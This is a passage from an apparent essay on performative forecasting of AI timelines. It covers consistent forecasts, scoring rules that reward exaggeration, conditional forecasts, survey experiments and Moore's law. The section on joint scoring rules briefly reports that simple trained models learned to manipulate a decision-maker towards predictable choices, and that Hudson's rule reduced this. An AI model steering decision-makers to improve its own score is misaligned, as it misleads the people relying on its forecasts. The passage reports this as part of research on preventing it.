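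A forecaster can't work out the consistent forecast unless she knows the response function, including how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera raises this objection to Grunberg and Modigliani, who concluded too optimistically that the main difficulty in social forecasting is getting the private forecast right. Suppose that, in the race, the laboratories would start their crash programme with a probability of one in six if no forecast were published. The private forecast is then 0.3. If a published forecast shifts that probability only half as far from one in six as it did before, the consistent forecast drops from 0.5 to about 0.36. Even an analyst who understood the technology perfectly would wrongly publish 0.5 if she overrated her credibility.

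Later work also narrowed the result. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled a whole economy trading under uncertainty and found that, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) claimed only that at least one correct forecast exists "conceptually" in most self-defeating cases.

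Palacio-Vera gets a different answer by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Both revise their expectations when these turn out wrong. With enough hermits, a public forecast can be correct whenever a private one could be, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. If everybody is a tracker, her credibility is the main obstacle, and a forecast that people fully believe can come true even if it had no basis beforehand. Laboratories are trackers in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it expected the others to. On this model, their behaviour would be hard to forecast publicly unless they trusted the forecaster.

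### Reactions with a threshold

The existence proof can fail if the response function has a jump. Suppose a government will slow AI down only if the published probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that an Automated Coder is certain to arrive by then without the slowdown and certain not to with it. Every forecast the analyst could publish is then wrong, because the event is certain if she publishes 0.5 or less and impossible if she publishes anything higher.

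Less extreme numbers can have the same effect. If the chance is 80% without the slowdown and 10% with it, she has nothing correct to publish, because publishing 80% would lead the government to act and publishing 10% would not. But a threshold doesn't always rule out a consistent forecast. If the chance without a slowdown is 40%, she can publish that number, the government will see no reason to act, and the forecast will stay correct.

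Real governments seldom have a threshold that everyone knows. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that a forecaster can average over anything she is unsure of when predicting how people will respond. Suppose she thinks the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance she assigns to a slowdown then rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The response function no longer jumps, and a forecast of 0.5 is consistent. Any finite group of people does react in jumps, but if the jumps are tiny, some forecast will be off by only a tiny amount.

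But her uncertainty doesn't make the government easier to predict. If its threshold is actually 0.45, publishing 0.5 will trigger the slowdown and the event won't happen. The forecast of 0.5 is correct only in that it matches what she should believe after publishing it.

### Publishing the forecast again

An analyst who doesn't know the response function could look for the consistent forecast by trial and error. She publishes a forecast of 0.3, finds out what the real chance has become, publishes that, and repeats the process.

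| Round | Published in the race | Published under alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the race she approaches 0.5 from below. Under alarm she keeps overshooting it, but by less each time. In both cases 60% of her error survives each round, because the response functions have slopes of 0.6 and −0.6. If *b* is the slope of a straight-line response and *f*\* is the consistent forecast, then after *n* rounds

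fₙ − f\* = bⁿ(f₀ − f\*)

The error shrinks toward zero if *b* is between −1 and 1. If *b* is −1, so that g(f) = 1 − f, her forecast alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

Steeper reactions make the problem worse. For the government whose threshold lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the response function has a slope of −5 in that range. An analyst who starts at 0.48, close to the consistent forecast of 0.5, will publish 0.6, then 0, then 1, then 0 again, and will never reach 0.5 by revising this way.

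Markets can have a similar problem. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 paper by Rothschild, who added public forecasts to a standard model of farm prices in which supply responds with a delay. Under certain stability conditions, the price swings shrank and the price settled if the forecast was perfect. If the forecast was even slightly off, the price never reached equilibrium.

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem because companies retrain their models on data that those models have influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges him more interest, which makes default more likely. They call such a prediction performative. Retraining the model on what the borrowers then did is like publishing the forecast again. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the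 outcomes it has influenced would leave it unchanged. For a single probability scored by squared error, a performatively stable model is a consistent forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if people react weakly enough compared with how sharply the loss, the penalty for error, curves around its minimum. Their condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature of the loss is at least γ everywhere, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. For the squared error of a single probability, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In the race and under alarm, ε is 0.6. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, which is also 0.6. If any of the assumptions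 fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a threshold reaction much like the government's makes the model alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

A bank with thousands of borrowers can measure how many default after each change to its model. An analyst forecasting Automated Coder can't observe that the chance has risen to 38%, because she will only see, once, whether it arrives. So revising an AI timeline every few months isn't this procedure. The revisions mostly respond to new information about the technology, and the analyst has no measured *g* to copy.

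### Why accuracy scores can reward exaggeration

Suppose the analyst does know the response function. She might still not publish the consistent forecast if she cares about her score. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the published probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Writing *g* for *g*(*f*), the expected score is

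g(1 − f)² + (1 − g)f² = g(1 − g) + (f − g)²

The term g(1 − g) measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when the real chance is one half. The term (f − g)² comes from the analyst's error. If her forecast can't affect the event, she can reduce only her error, so she does best to publish what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. If her forecast does affect the event, she can also improve her score by making the event more predictable.

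| Published forecast | Real chance in the race | Expected score | Real chance under alarm | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the race, the only correct forecast gets the worst score. Publishing 0 is out by 20 percentage points, but it discourages the laboratories so much that the outcome becomes fairly easy to predict. Publishing 1 encourages them and makes the outcome just as predictable. If the response is a straight line and each extra ten points on the forecast adds more than five points to the real chance, publishing 0 or 1 gives the best score. Under alarm, exaggerating would worsen the analyst's score, because governments would respond in ways that made her forecast less accurate.

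Under alarm, it is partly luck that the analyst scores best by publishing the consistent forecast, because that forecast happens to be one half. If the response were g(f) = 0.64 − 0.6f, the consistent forecast would be 0.4, but she would score best by publishing about 0.43, which would lower the real chance to 0.38. Her expected score would be less than 0.002 better than if she published 0.4, so she might publish 0.4 anyway.

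Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives only honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts have no influence, the only consistent forecast can score worse than another forecast. This can happen even when the reaction is weak enough for republication to converge. Under mild assumptions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent unless it is 0 or 1. With the Brier score, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most the steepest slope of the response function multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. They also simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes and found that the best-scoring list of probabilities was, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the list it brought about.

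For yes-or-no questions, if the strength of people's reactions has a known limit, one can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as one likes. But such a rule might have to pay a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one half. No rule can guarantee arbitrary accuracy when there are more than two outcomes. A timeline covers many possible years, so this remedy wouldn't work for one even with unlimited money.

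Forecasts of quantities have a milder version of the problem. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a policymaker who uses a forecast and thereby changes the quantity it predicts. The paper concludes that when forecasts are scored by squared error, the best forecast is unbiased if the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, because she can then fully correct for the reaction. If she is unsure of the reaction, the best forecast is generally biased, because the bias adds a predictable error but makes the outcome less variable.

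Stable and optimal predictions are therefore different things. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss after people react to it. One of their examples, slightly simplified, is a coin whose chance of heads is ½ + μ + εθ when the published prediction is ½ + θ. The stable prediction has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the stable prediction is 62.5%, which is correct. The optimal prediction is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time.

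They also show that stable and optimal predictions lie close together if people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. For the race, their bound allows a gap of up to 0.6, so it does not guarantee that the two are close. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining leads to the worst-scoring prediction when ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β. The race is in that range, so an analyst who keeps correcting her forecast will end up with the worst possible expected score.

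The consistent forecast is still honest, but one can't judge forecasters by their scores alone if their readers can change the outcome. A forecaster can also escape the temptation if her forecast has little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market comes close to a consistent forecast if each trader has only a small influence on the price, because a small trader can't make the event more predictable and can only try to predict it correctly.

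### Forecasts that depend on a decision

The analyst in the threshold example can still give the government a correct forecast by publishing two probabilities for an Automated Coder, 100% if the government does nothing and 0% if it slows AI down. Both will be right whatever the government decides after reading them. In the race, the chance is 80% with a crash programme and 20% without one. Her forecast changes how likely the programme is, but it doesn't change either of those chances.

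Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when this is safe. They make the same point about a threshold with Covid-19 cases and distancing rules. Write Y for the outcome, A for the decision and F for the forecast. A conditional forecast is unaffected by its own publication if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

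where do(F) means that somebody publishes F. In words, once one knows what was decided, learning which forecast had been published would tell one nothing more about the outcome.

They prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the decision separates the forecast from the outcome in the causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If the graph allows any other connection between the forecast and the outcome, a correct forecast may still exist, but it isn't guaranteed.

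A forecast conditional on the government's decision can still fail if it affects the outcome in another way. If investors react to the analyst's forecast by paying for more data centres, an Automated Coder may become more likely even if the government does exactly what she assumed. She would then have to make her forecast conditional on investment too. Adding more decisions soon becomes unwieldy, since ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 combinations.

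A forecast of what will happen if the government slows AI down can also fail because publishing it changes what a slowdown indicates about the technology. Suppose there is an even chance that the technology is close. With a slowdown, an Automated Coder has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if the technology is close, and no chance if it isn't. Without a published forecast, the government will slow AI down only if it sees for itself that the technology is close, so the analyst is correct to think privately that the chance given a slowdown is 60%. But if she publishes this forecast and it alarms the government so much that it slows AI down in either case, a slowdown no longer indicates that the technology is close, and the chance given a slowdown falls to 30%. Publishing the forecast makes it wrong even though it affects the outcome only through the government's decision.

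So a forecaster has to ask both why people would make the decision and what would follow from it. A forecast conditional on "a slowdown announced next month because of a new treaty" is safer than one conditional on "a slowdown". Published conditional AI forecasts vary a good deal in how precisely they state such assumptions.

### Paying forecasters to disagree

Nobody can check a conditional forecast about a decision that wasn't taken, a problem that unconditional forecasts don't have. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates the danger with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which can be adapted to AI policy. Suppose a minister is choosing between two safety programmes, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. She relies on one forecaster, whom she'll pay according to the score of his forecast for the programme she chooses.

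If the forecaster is honest, the minister picks the first programme. He then forecasts a 50% chance of success and expects a Brier score of 0.25. If he claims that the first programme has only a 20% chance of success, she picks the second. He honestly forecasts a 25% chance for that one and expects a score of about 0.19. The better programme never runs, so nobody discovers the lie. The original example uses a logarithmic score, under which he also gains by lying. He benefits when the minister chooses the programme whose outcome is easiest to predict, even if that programme is likely to fail.

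Hudson proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each for how far he outscores the others, with the payments adding up to zero. No forecaster then gains by steering the minister towards an easier question, because it becomes equally easy for his rivals. Suppose the minister believes the most favourable forecast for each programme. If one forecaster dishonestly gives the first programme a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, she still chooses the first, and the dishonest forecaster expects to lose by 0.09. If he instead claims that the second programme has an 80% chance, she chooses that one, and he expects to lose by about 0.30.

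In Hudson's model, the minister picks the better programme in every equilibrium, and the forecasters are honest about the one she picks. No other kind of scoring achieves this without treating some outcomes or forecasters differently from the start. The rule does not reward honesty about the programme she rejects, but a large enough lie about it would let a competitor gain by getting her to choose it. Hudson also trained simple models with this rule in a toy environment, which reduced manipulation and removed some manipulation that the models had already learned.

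The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. That might be roughly true of copies of one AI system, which are the forecasters he mainly has in mind. But people who forecast AI disagree because nobody knows the true probabilities, and the best informed of them often work for the laboratories. The minister must also commit to a rule for acting on conflicting advice, and she may find it hard to always believe the optimist.

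Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally fail for conditional forecasts and suggest two other remedies. One is to base part of the forecaster's pay on how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that both have an interest in a good decision. The decision-maker must then say in advance how much she values each outcome. The other is to score the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the gap between his forecast and the probabilities it brought about, which removes the reward for making events predictable.

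### Several correct forecasts

The existence proof doesn't promise that there is only one consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. For a published probability *f*, the real one is

g(f) = f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9)

The bracketed product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are consistent. A newspaper that keeps correcting its forecast will end up at 0.1 if it starts at 0.5, and at 0.9 if it starts at 0.7. Both final forecasts are correct, but the bank will probably survive in one case and probably fail in the other. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

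Most people would want the newspaper to publish 0.1 because they think bank runs are bad. That is a value judgement, and it is much harder to make for AI. If 20% and 80% were both consistent forecasts of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, a forecaster who thinks the technology will cure diseases and one who thinks it will kill everybody could choose different figures without either lying.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe two attitudes to this problem, which they take from Khosrowi. On the mitigation view, forecasters should model how people will react and correct for it. On the appraisal view, the influence may be good, and forecasters may take its effects into account. Khosrowi objects to both, because mitigation may discard useful influence, while appraisal may let values into the model and make it less credible. Mitigation also can't settle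 which forecast to give when several would each be correct after people reacted to them, because correcting for the reaction rules none of them out.

Even when only one forecast is consistent, the forecaster still has to make a judgement, because she can choose to publish nothing. In the race, silence leaves the chance of an Automated Coder at 30%, and publishing the one correct forecast raises it to 50%. If she thinks that event is dangerous, publishing makes things worse in her view, even though the forecast is correct. Fybish and Susnjak give a medical parallel, in which a model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The forecaster could instead lower the chance to 20% by publishing 0% in the race, or 100% under alarm. Either forecast would be a lie, and readers who found out would stop reacting as they had. A forecaster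 therefore needs to know which way people will react if she wants to do good by exaggerating, and how strongly if she wants to be accurate.

Nobody has measured the response function for AI. Measuring it directly would require publishing different forecasts in otherwise similar worlds, and we can observe only one. Even the sign of its slope is unknown. Kokotajlo in effect guessed that it is negative when he argued that a scenario would alert the public more than it would encourage the companies. Races and alarms can also occur together. If the analyst thinks each equally likely, the two response functions average to 0.5 whatever she publishes, so her forecast appears to have no effect even though everybody is reacting to it. It would therefore be more useful to measure the reactions separately, starting with what investors, officials and engineers do differently after reading a forecast.

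## Experiments: what reading a forecast does to people's choices

Researchers can measure how individuals react to a forecast by randomly assigning them different forecasts and comparing what they do next. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the forecast. Some of the best evidence of this kind is about elections. Voters decide an election together, but hardly any could decide it alone, and most readers of AI forecasts have about as little individual influence over AI.

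### Forecasts of an easy win

Traditional polls estimate each candidate's share of the vote. Newer election forecasts also give each candidate's probability of winning, which sounds far more decisive. A candidate heading for 55% of the vote has an 87% chance of winning, given typical polling errors. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested how voters react to these probabilities.

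In the first experiment, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an imaginary Senate race between a candidate who shared most of their views and one who didn't. Some read the first candidate's expected vote share, some read her chance of winning, and some read both. People who saw only the chance of winning were 7 points more certain of the result, on a 100-point scale, than people who saw only the vote share. They also expected a bigger win. For the same race, people who read that the candidate was expected to get 55% of the vote predicted 56.5% on average, while people who read that she had an 87% chance of winning predicted 64.6%. Part of the reason may be that some people mistook the probability for a vote share. About 9% of those who saw only a probability seem to have done so.

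Around 93% of people in every group said they would vote, but they gave up nothing by saying so. In a second experiment, Westwood and colleagues made voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and had them play five rounds, each time on one of two teams. In each round a player could pay $1 to vote, which she understood would improve her team's chance of winning. She gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, she saw a vote share and a chance of winning for her team, both of which the researchers had set at random.

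Players voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Compared with even odds, a 70% chance of winning lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90% chance lowered it by 6.9 (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). Being far behind seems to have discouraged players about as much as being far ahead. Vote shares had no detectable effect, but they ranged only from 40% to 60%, so the experiment could have missed an effect.

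Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so a player who cared only about money should have paid the $1 to vote only if her vote had more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the round. The chance is rarely that high with more than a few players. People seem to have judged only roughly whether their vote might matter, and to have doubted it when the forecast was lopsided.

This supports premise 4 of the abdication argument, that forecasts lead people who hear them to put less effort into deciding. But the effect depends on the probability given. If AI forecasts worked the same way, a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 would discourage hardly anyone, while a claim that AGI is inevitable would discourage both those who want to slow AI down and those who want to speed it up. If it discouraged both groups equally, the outcome might not change, even though fewer people had taken part in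 choosing it.

Some evidence from real elections points the same way. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. They also describe the night of the 2018 congressional elections, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of taking the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The early counts may have misled some traders directly, but little else was happening that could explain the bond market's move, so investors may well have reacted within minutes to the mistaken forecast.

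### Polls and the majority

A poll can also influence people by showing them what others think. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for three policies in a referendum: fewer troops in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public funding of elections. After some unrelated questions, each person read a figure for public support, drawn at random from between 20% and 80%, and answered again. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% raised people's own support by about 8 percentage points.

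That is a slope of about 0.14, so a poll that overstated support by ten points would add about 1.4 points to actual support. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for election funding, and only the free trade result was statistically significant by itself. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that people had weaker opinions about free trade, which cut across party lines, and knew less about what others thought of it. Everyone in the experiment saw a poll figure, so the experiment can't show how publishing a poll compares with publishing nothing.

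Another experiment, described in LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018), compared people who saw poll results with people who didn't, and found that the two groups held much the same opinions. On vaccination, however, those who revised their idea of what others thought also tended to move towards the majority. *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion* (Toff, 2018) found further evidence that media reports of public opinion can be self-reinforcing, again only under some conditions. A deliberate slowdown of AI may be the kind of unfamiliar issue on which polls sway people, but these experiments didn't cover it.

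### A prediction of the reader's own choice

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox to study predictions of what one person will do, whereas election forecasts and polls are about many people.

A participant sees two boxes, A and B, and may take both or only Box B. Box A contains $1. She learns that an AI system has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the system predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She doesn't know the prediction, and her choice can't change what is in the box.

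Taking both boxes always earns her $1 more than taking Box B alone. But if she believes that the AI can predict her, she may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find $3 in it, while people who take both tend to find it empty. By this reasoning, if *p* is the probability that the prediction matches her choice, taking only Box B earns an average of 3*p* dollars and taking both earns 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only Box B then looks better when *p* is above two-thirds. Decision theorists call this evidential reasoning, because she treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Under causal reasoning she would take both boxes, because her choice can't affect what is in them.

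No AI had actually predicted anything; the researchers only described the boxes that way. Other participants learned that a random device had decided what was in Box B. Another experiment used everyday situations. In one, a company has interviewed the participant and already made its final decision, based on a prediction about whether she would interview elsewhere. She must decide whether to accept an interview with a second company. Declining can't win her the first job, but some people declined anyway. The table shows how many people gave up the sure gain in each experiment.

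| Task | Participants | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, with a picture of a robot or a wheel | 200 | 41.0% | not tested | 26.0% |
| Boxes, with no interaction beforehand | 601, with the row below | 45.0% | not tested | 15.3% |
| Boxes, after a chat with the AI or practice draws | | 42.0% | not tested | 15.3% |
| Everyday situations | 303 | 26.7% | 36.6% | 10.6% |

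Pooling their box experiments, Naito and Shirado estimate that an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). About 43% of the people who faced the AI gave up the dollar. Compared with everyone taking both boxes, that rate would cut average earnings by 10.7% if Box B were always full and by 42.9% if it were always empty.

They conclude that many people treat AI as an authority on what they will do. Some of their results make this less certain. In the experiment with 601 people, those who faced the AI expected it, on average, to be right about 62% of the time, which is below the two-thirds at which evidential reasoning favours taking one box. People who took one box rated its accuracy about the same as people who took both. Some of those who took one box said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected, which would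 have left them with an empty box if they had guessed its prediction correctly. Human experts also had a larger effect than AI in the everyday situations, so people's deference doesn't seem to be specific to AI. Still, the mere existence of a prediction changed what many people did, although it gave them no new way to affect the outcome.

In the last experiment, 201 people chose between the boxes five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted that 100 of them would take a single box and that the other 101 would take both. Box B was always empty for the people predicted to take both, and by the final round only 30.6% of them still took it alone. Among those predicted to take a single box, the share who did so stayed about the same. The AI's overall accuracy therefore rose from 50.7% to 59.2% without any change in its predictions, though someone who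 saw only its scores might have thought it was learning.

Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could happen even if people didn't defer to the AI, because anyone who keeps finding Box B empty has a good reason to take the dollar as well. But Box B was empty only because of the prediction, much as the hiring algorithm's rating kept the man in Véliz's example out of work. It is more puzzling that the people for whom the AI always predicted a single box mostly didn't learn to take both, which would have earned them $4 each time. Perhaps someone who collects $3 and sees that the AI predicted the choice correctly has no reason to look for a mistake.

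The head of an AI laboratory who hears that her company is certain to race is in a somewhat similar position to these participants. Her choice is still open, but she may treat the prediction as a fact about herself. Unlike the participants, she has months to think, advisers who will argue with her, and far more than a dollar at stake.

### Dates and dangers

Few experiments have varied the date in an AI forecast, which is what forecasters argue about most. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read no forecast. The others read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many jobs, including software engineering, teaching and nursing, by either 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about job losses or more supportive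 of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. On average, people who read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than those who read none, but they didn't want different policies.

In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible. In early 2024, someone who read that AI would be able to replace nurses within two years could easily have dismissed it. Menon and Zhang didn't test how much people believed the dates. They could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be about 0.11 standard deviations.

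Kokotajlo's defence of *AI 2027* depends on the public reacting usefully to a warning. This experiment gives him little support, and it fits Elmore's view that timelines are a poor way to persuade people. But the experiment tested a paragraph with a date in it, which is a much weaker treatment than a long story like *AI 2027*.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested something closer to a scenario in two randomised experiments, on science funding and satellite cybersecurity. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under a possible future policy. Others read an expert's story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated. The personal stories reliably made distant risks feel closer, but whether they changed support for a policy depended on the subject.

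Warnings about catastrophe might also divert attention from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

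In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points on the same scale, but the effect on a ten-point scale was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as one would expect if the headlines had distracted them from those harms. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the difference did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

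The experiments show no consistent sign of distraction among ordinary readers, which weakens one version of Farrell's complaint that AI scenarios crowd out other futures. But people answering a survey can rate every danger as serious, so the experiments can't show how a parliament would divide its time among those dangers.

Raising concern is also different from getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and messages about existential risk least.

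Huang worried that readers of *AI 2027* would conclude that the future is fixed. A direct test would measure whether people feel less able to influence AI after reading a forecast, but no such experiment has come to light. Nor has a randomised test of how people respond to the claim that AI is inevitable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. Nvidia's William Dally, for example, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". The voting game gives some reason to expect such claims to discourage people, and researchers could easily test this by showing some people Dally's testimony and others a version without that claim.

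Researchers are still running experiments on related questions. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered for June 2026, randomly assigns people to one of three videos, then measures their expectations about work and their support for regulating AI. It also records whether they sign up to improve their skills, which is evidence of what they do as well as what they think.

### People closer to the decisions

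Most of these experiments used members of the public, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with at least a master's-level understanding of machine learning or a year of relevant work. Participants rated statements about AI before and after a short reading on its risks, and their beliefs didn't change significantly. People who already know the arguments may learn little from a few pages, which is probably also true of most laboratory heads.

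*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) includes an experiment in which researchers asked a random group of officials to think about children born in their community today. All the officials then rated AI's likely effect on the United States up to 2100, from very negative to very positive. The prompt had no statistically significant effect on their ratings. It encouraged officials to think further ahead but gave them no forecast, so the result indicates little about how they would react to one.

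No known randomised study tests how laboratory heads or government ministers respond to AI forecasts. So few people run leading laboratories that an experiment on them could hardly produce a reliable estimate of the average effect. The average might also be the wrong thing to measure, because a forecast that has no effect on thousands of survey respondents could still matter a great deal if it persuades one president or chief executive.

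There are enough legislators to run an experiment on them. Researchers could send half of them a briefing with a single forecast date for Automated Coder, and the other half a briefing with one date if there is a race and another if there is a slowdown, then compare which bills the two groups support. This would test whether conditional forecasts help people choose, as Sarma and colleagues hope.

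Even that experiment would miss part of the effect of publishing a forecast. In a survey, each person reads the forecast privately and has no reason to think anyone else is reacting to it. When somebody publishes an AI timeline, the head of one laboratory knows that her competitors and their investors have read it too. In a stag hunt, she might ignore the forecast's argument and still speed up because she expects the others to believe it.

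## Historical cases: forecasts that changed what they described

Chipmakers spent decades reacting to Moore's law, a forecast each knew its rivals had read. Such cases involve whole industries and governments, which survey experiments can't study. But nobody can rerun history without the forecast, so evidence that it changed events comes from timing, documents and the recollections of people who often had a stake in how the story was told.

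### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker. For each year, he counted the components on the kind of chip that cost least per component. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he then drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The number of components was doubling every year. Ten more doublings would multiply the roughly 60 components on a chip by 1,024, and Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, forecast 65,000 for 1975.

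Gordon Moore cared less about the figure in his forecast than about persuading readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. In a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, he explained that most of the circuits had until then gone into expensive machines such as Minuteman missiles. He said the precision of the forecast "wasn't even important" for his argument.

Moore's forecast still turned out to be fairly accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years, so chips had about half as many components as Moore predicted. His 1975 review of the forecast, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributes much of the gain to packing components more tightly. Lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres to 5, which makes room for 25 times as many components if the gaps between the lines shrink by the same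 factor. Moore now expected the number of components to double every two years.

This early success is weak evidence that the forecast caused anything, because the trend was already several years old when Moore published his forecast. The evidence is better for later decades. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore used the law to push his engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel, which he co-founded, could keep to the curve only if other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment in time. So Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and then international roadmaps, which set out what companies needed to have ready and when. Sarma and colleagues note that the Semiconductor Industry Association's roadmap used Moore's law as its baseline.

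A roadmap helps companies coordinate their investments. A company that makes machines for printing circuits doesn't want to spend a fortune on a finer one that no chipmaker is ready to use, and a chipmaker can't design for a machine that doesn't exist. If both expect the machine by the same date, both can invest. Moore's forecast had also become a target. He told Scientific American that it had "become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and so made the effort.

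The curve helped Intel's rivals too. Moore called it the best thing he ever did to the Japanese semiconductor industry. Once Japanese companies saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, they knew where the industry was going, and they became formidable competitors. Each company then tried to advance faster than the curve predicted.

No one knows how much Moore's law and the roadmaps sped up improvements in chips. Moore's testimony is valuable, but he was praising a law named after him. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, asks whether the improvement was inevitable. Smaller components were cheaper, so chipmakers would have pursued them even without Moore's law. The roadmaps probably made progress steadier, and perhaps faster, but we can't compare it with progress in a semiconductor industry that had no roadmaps.

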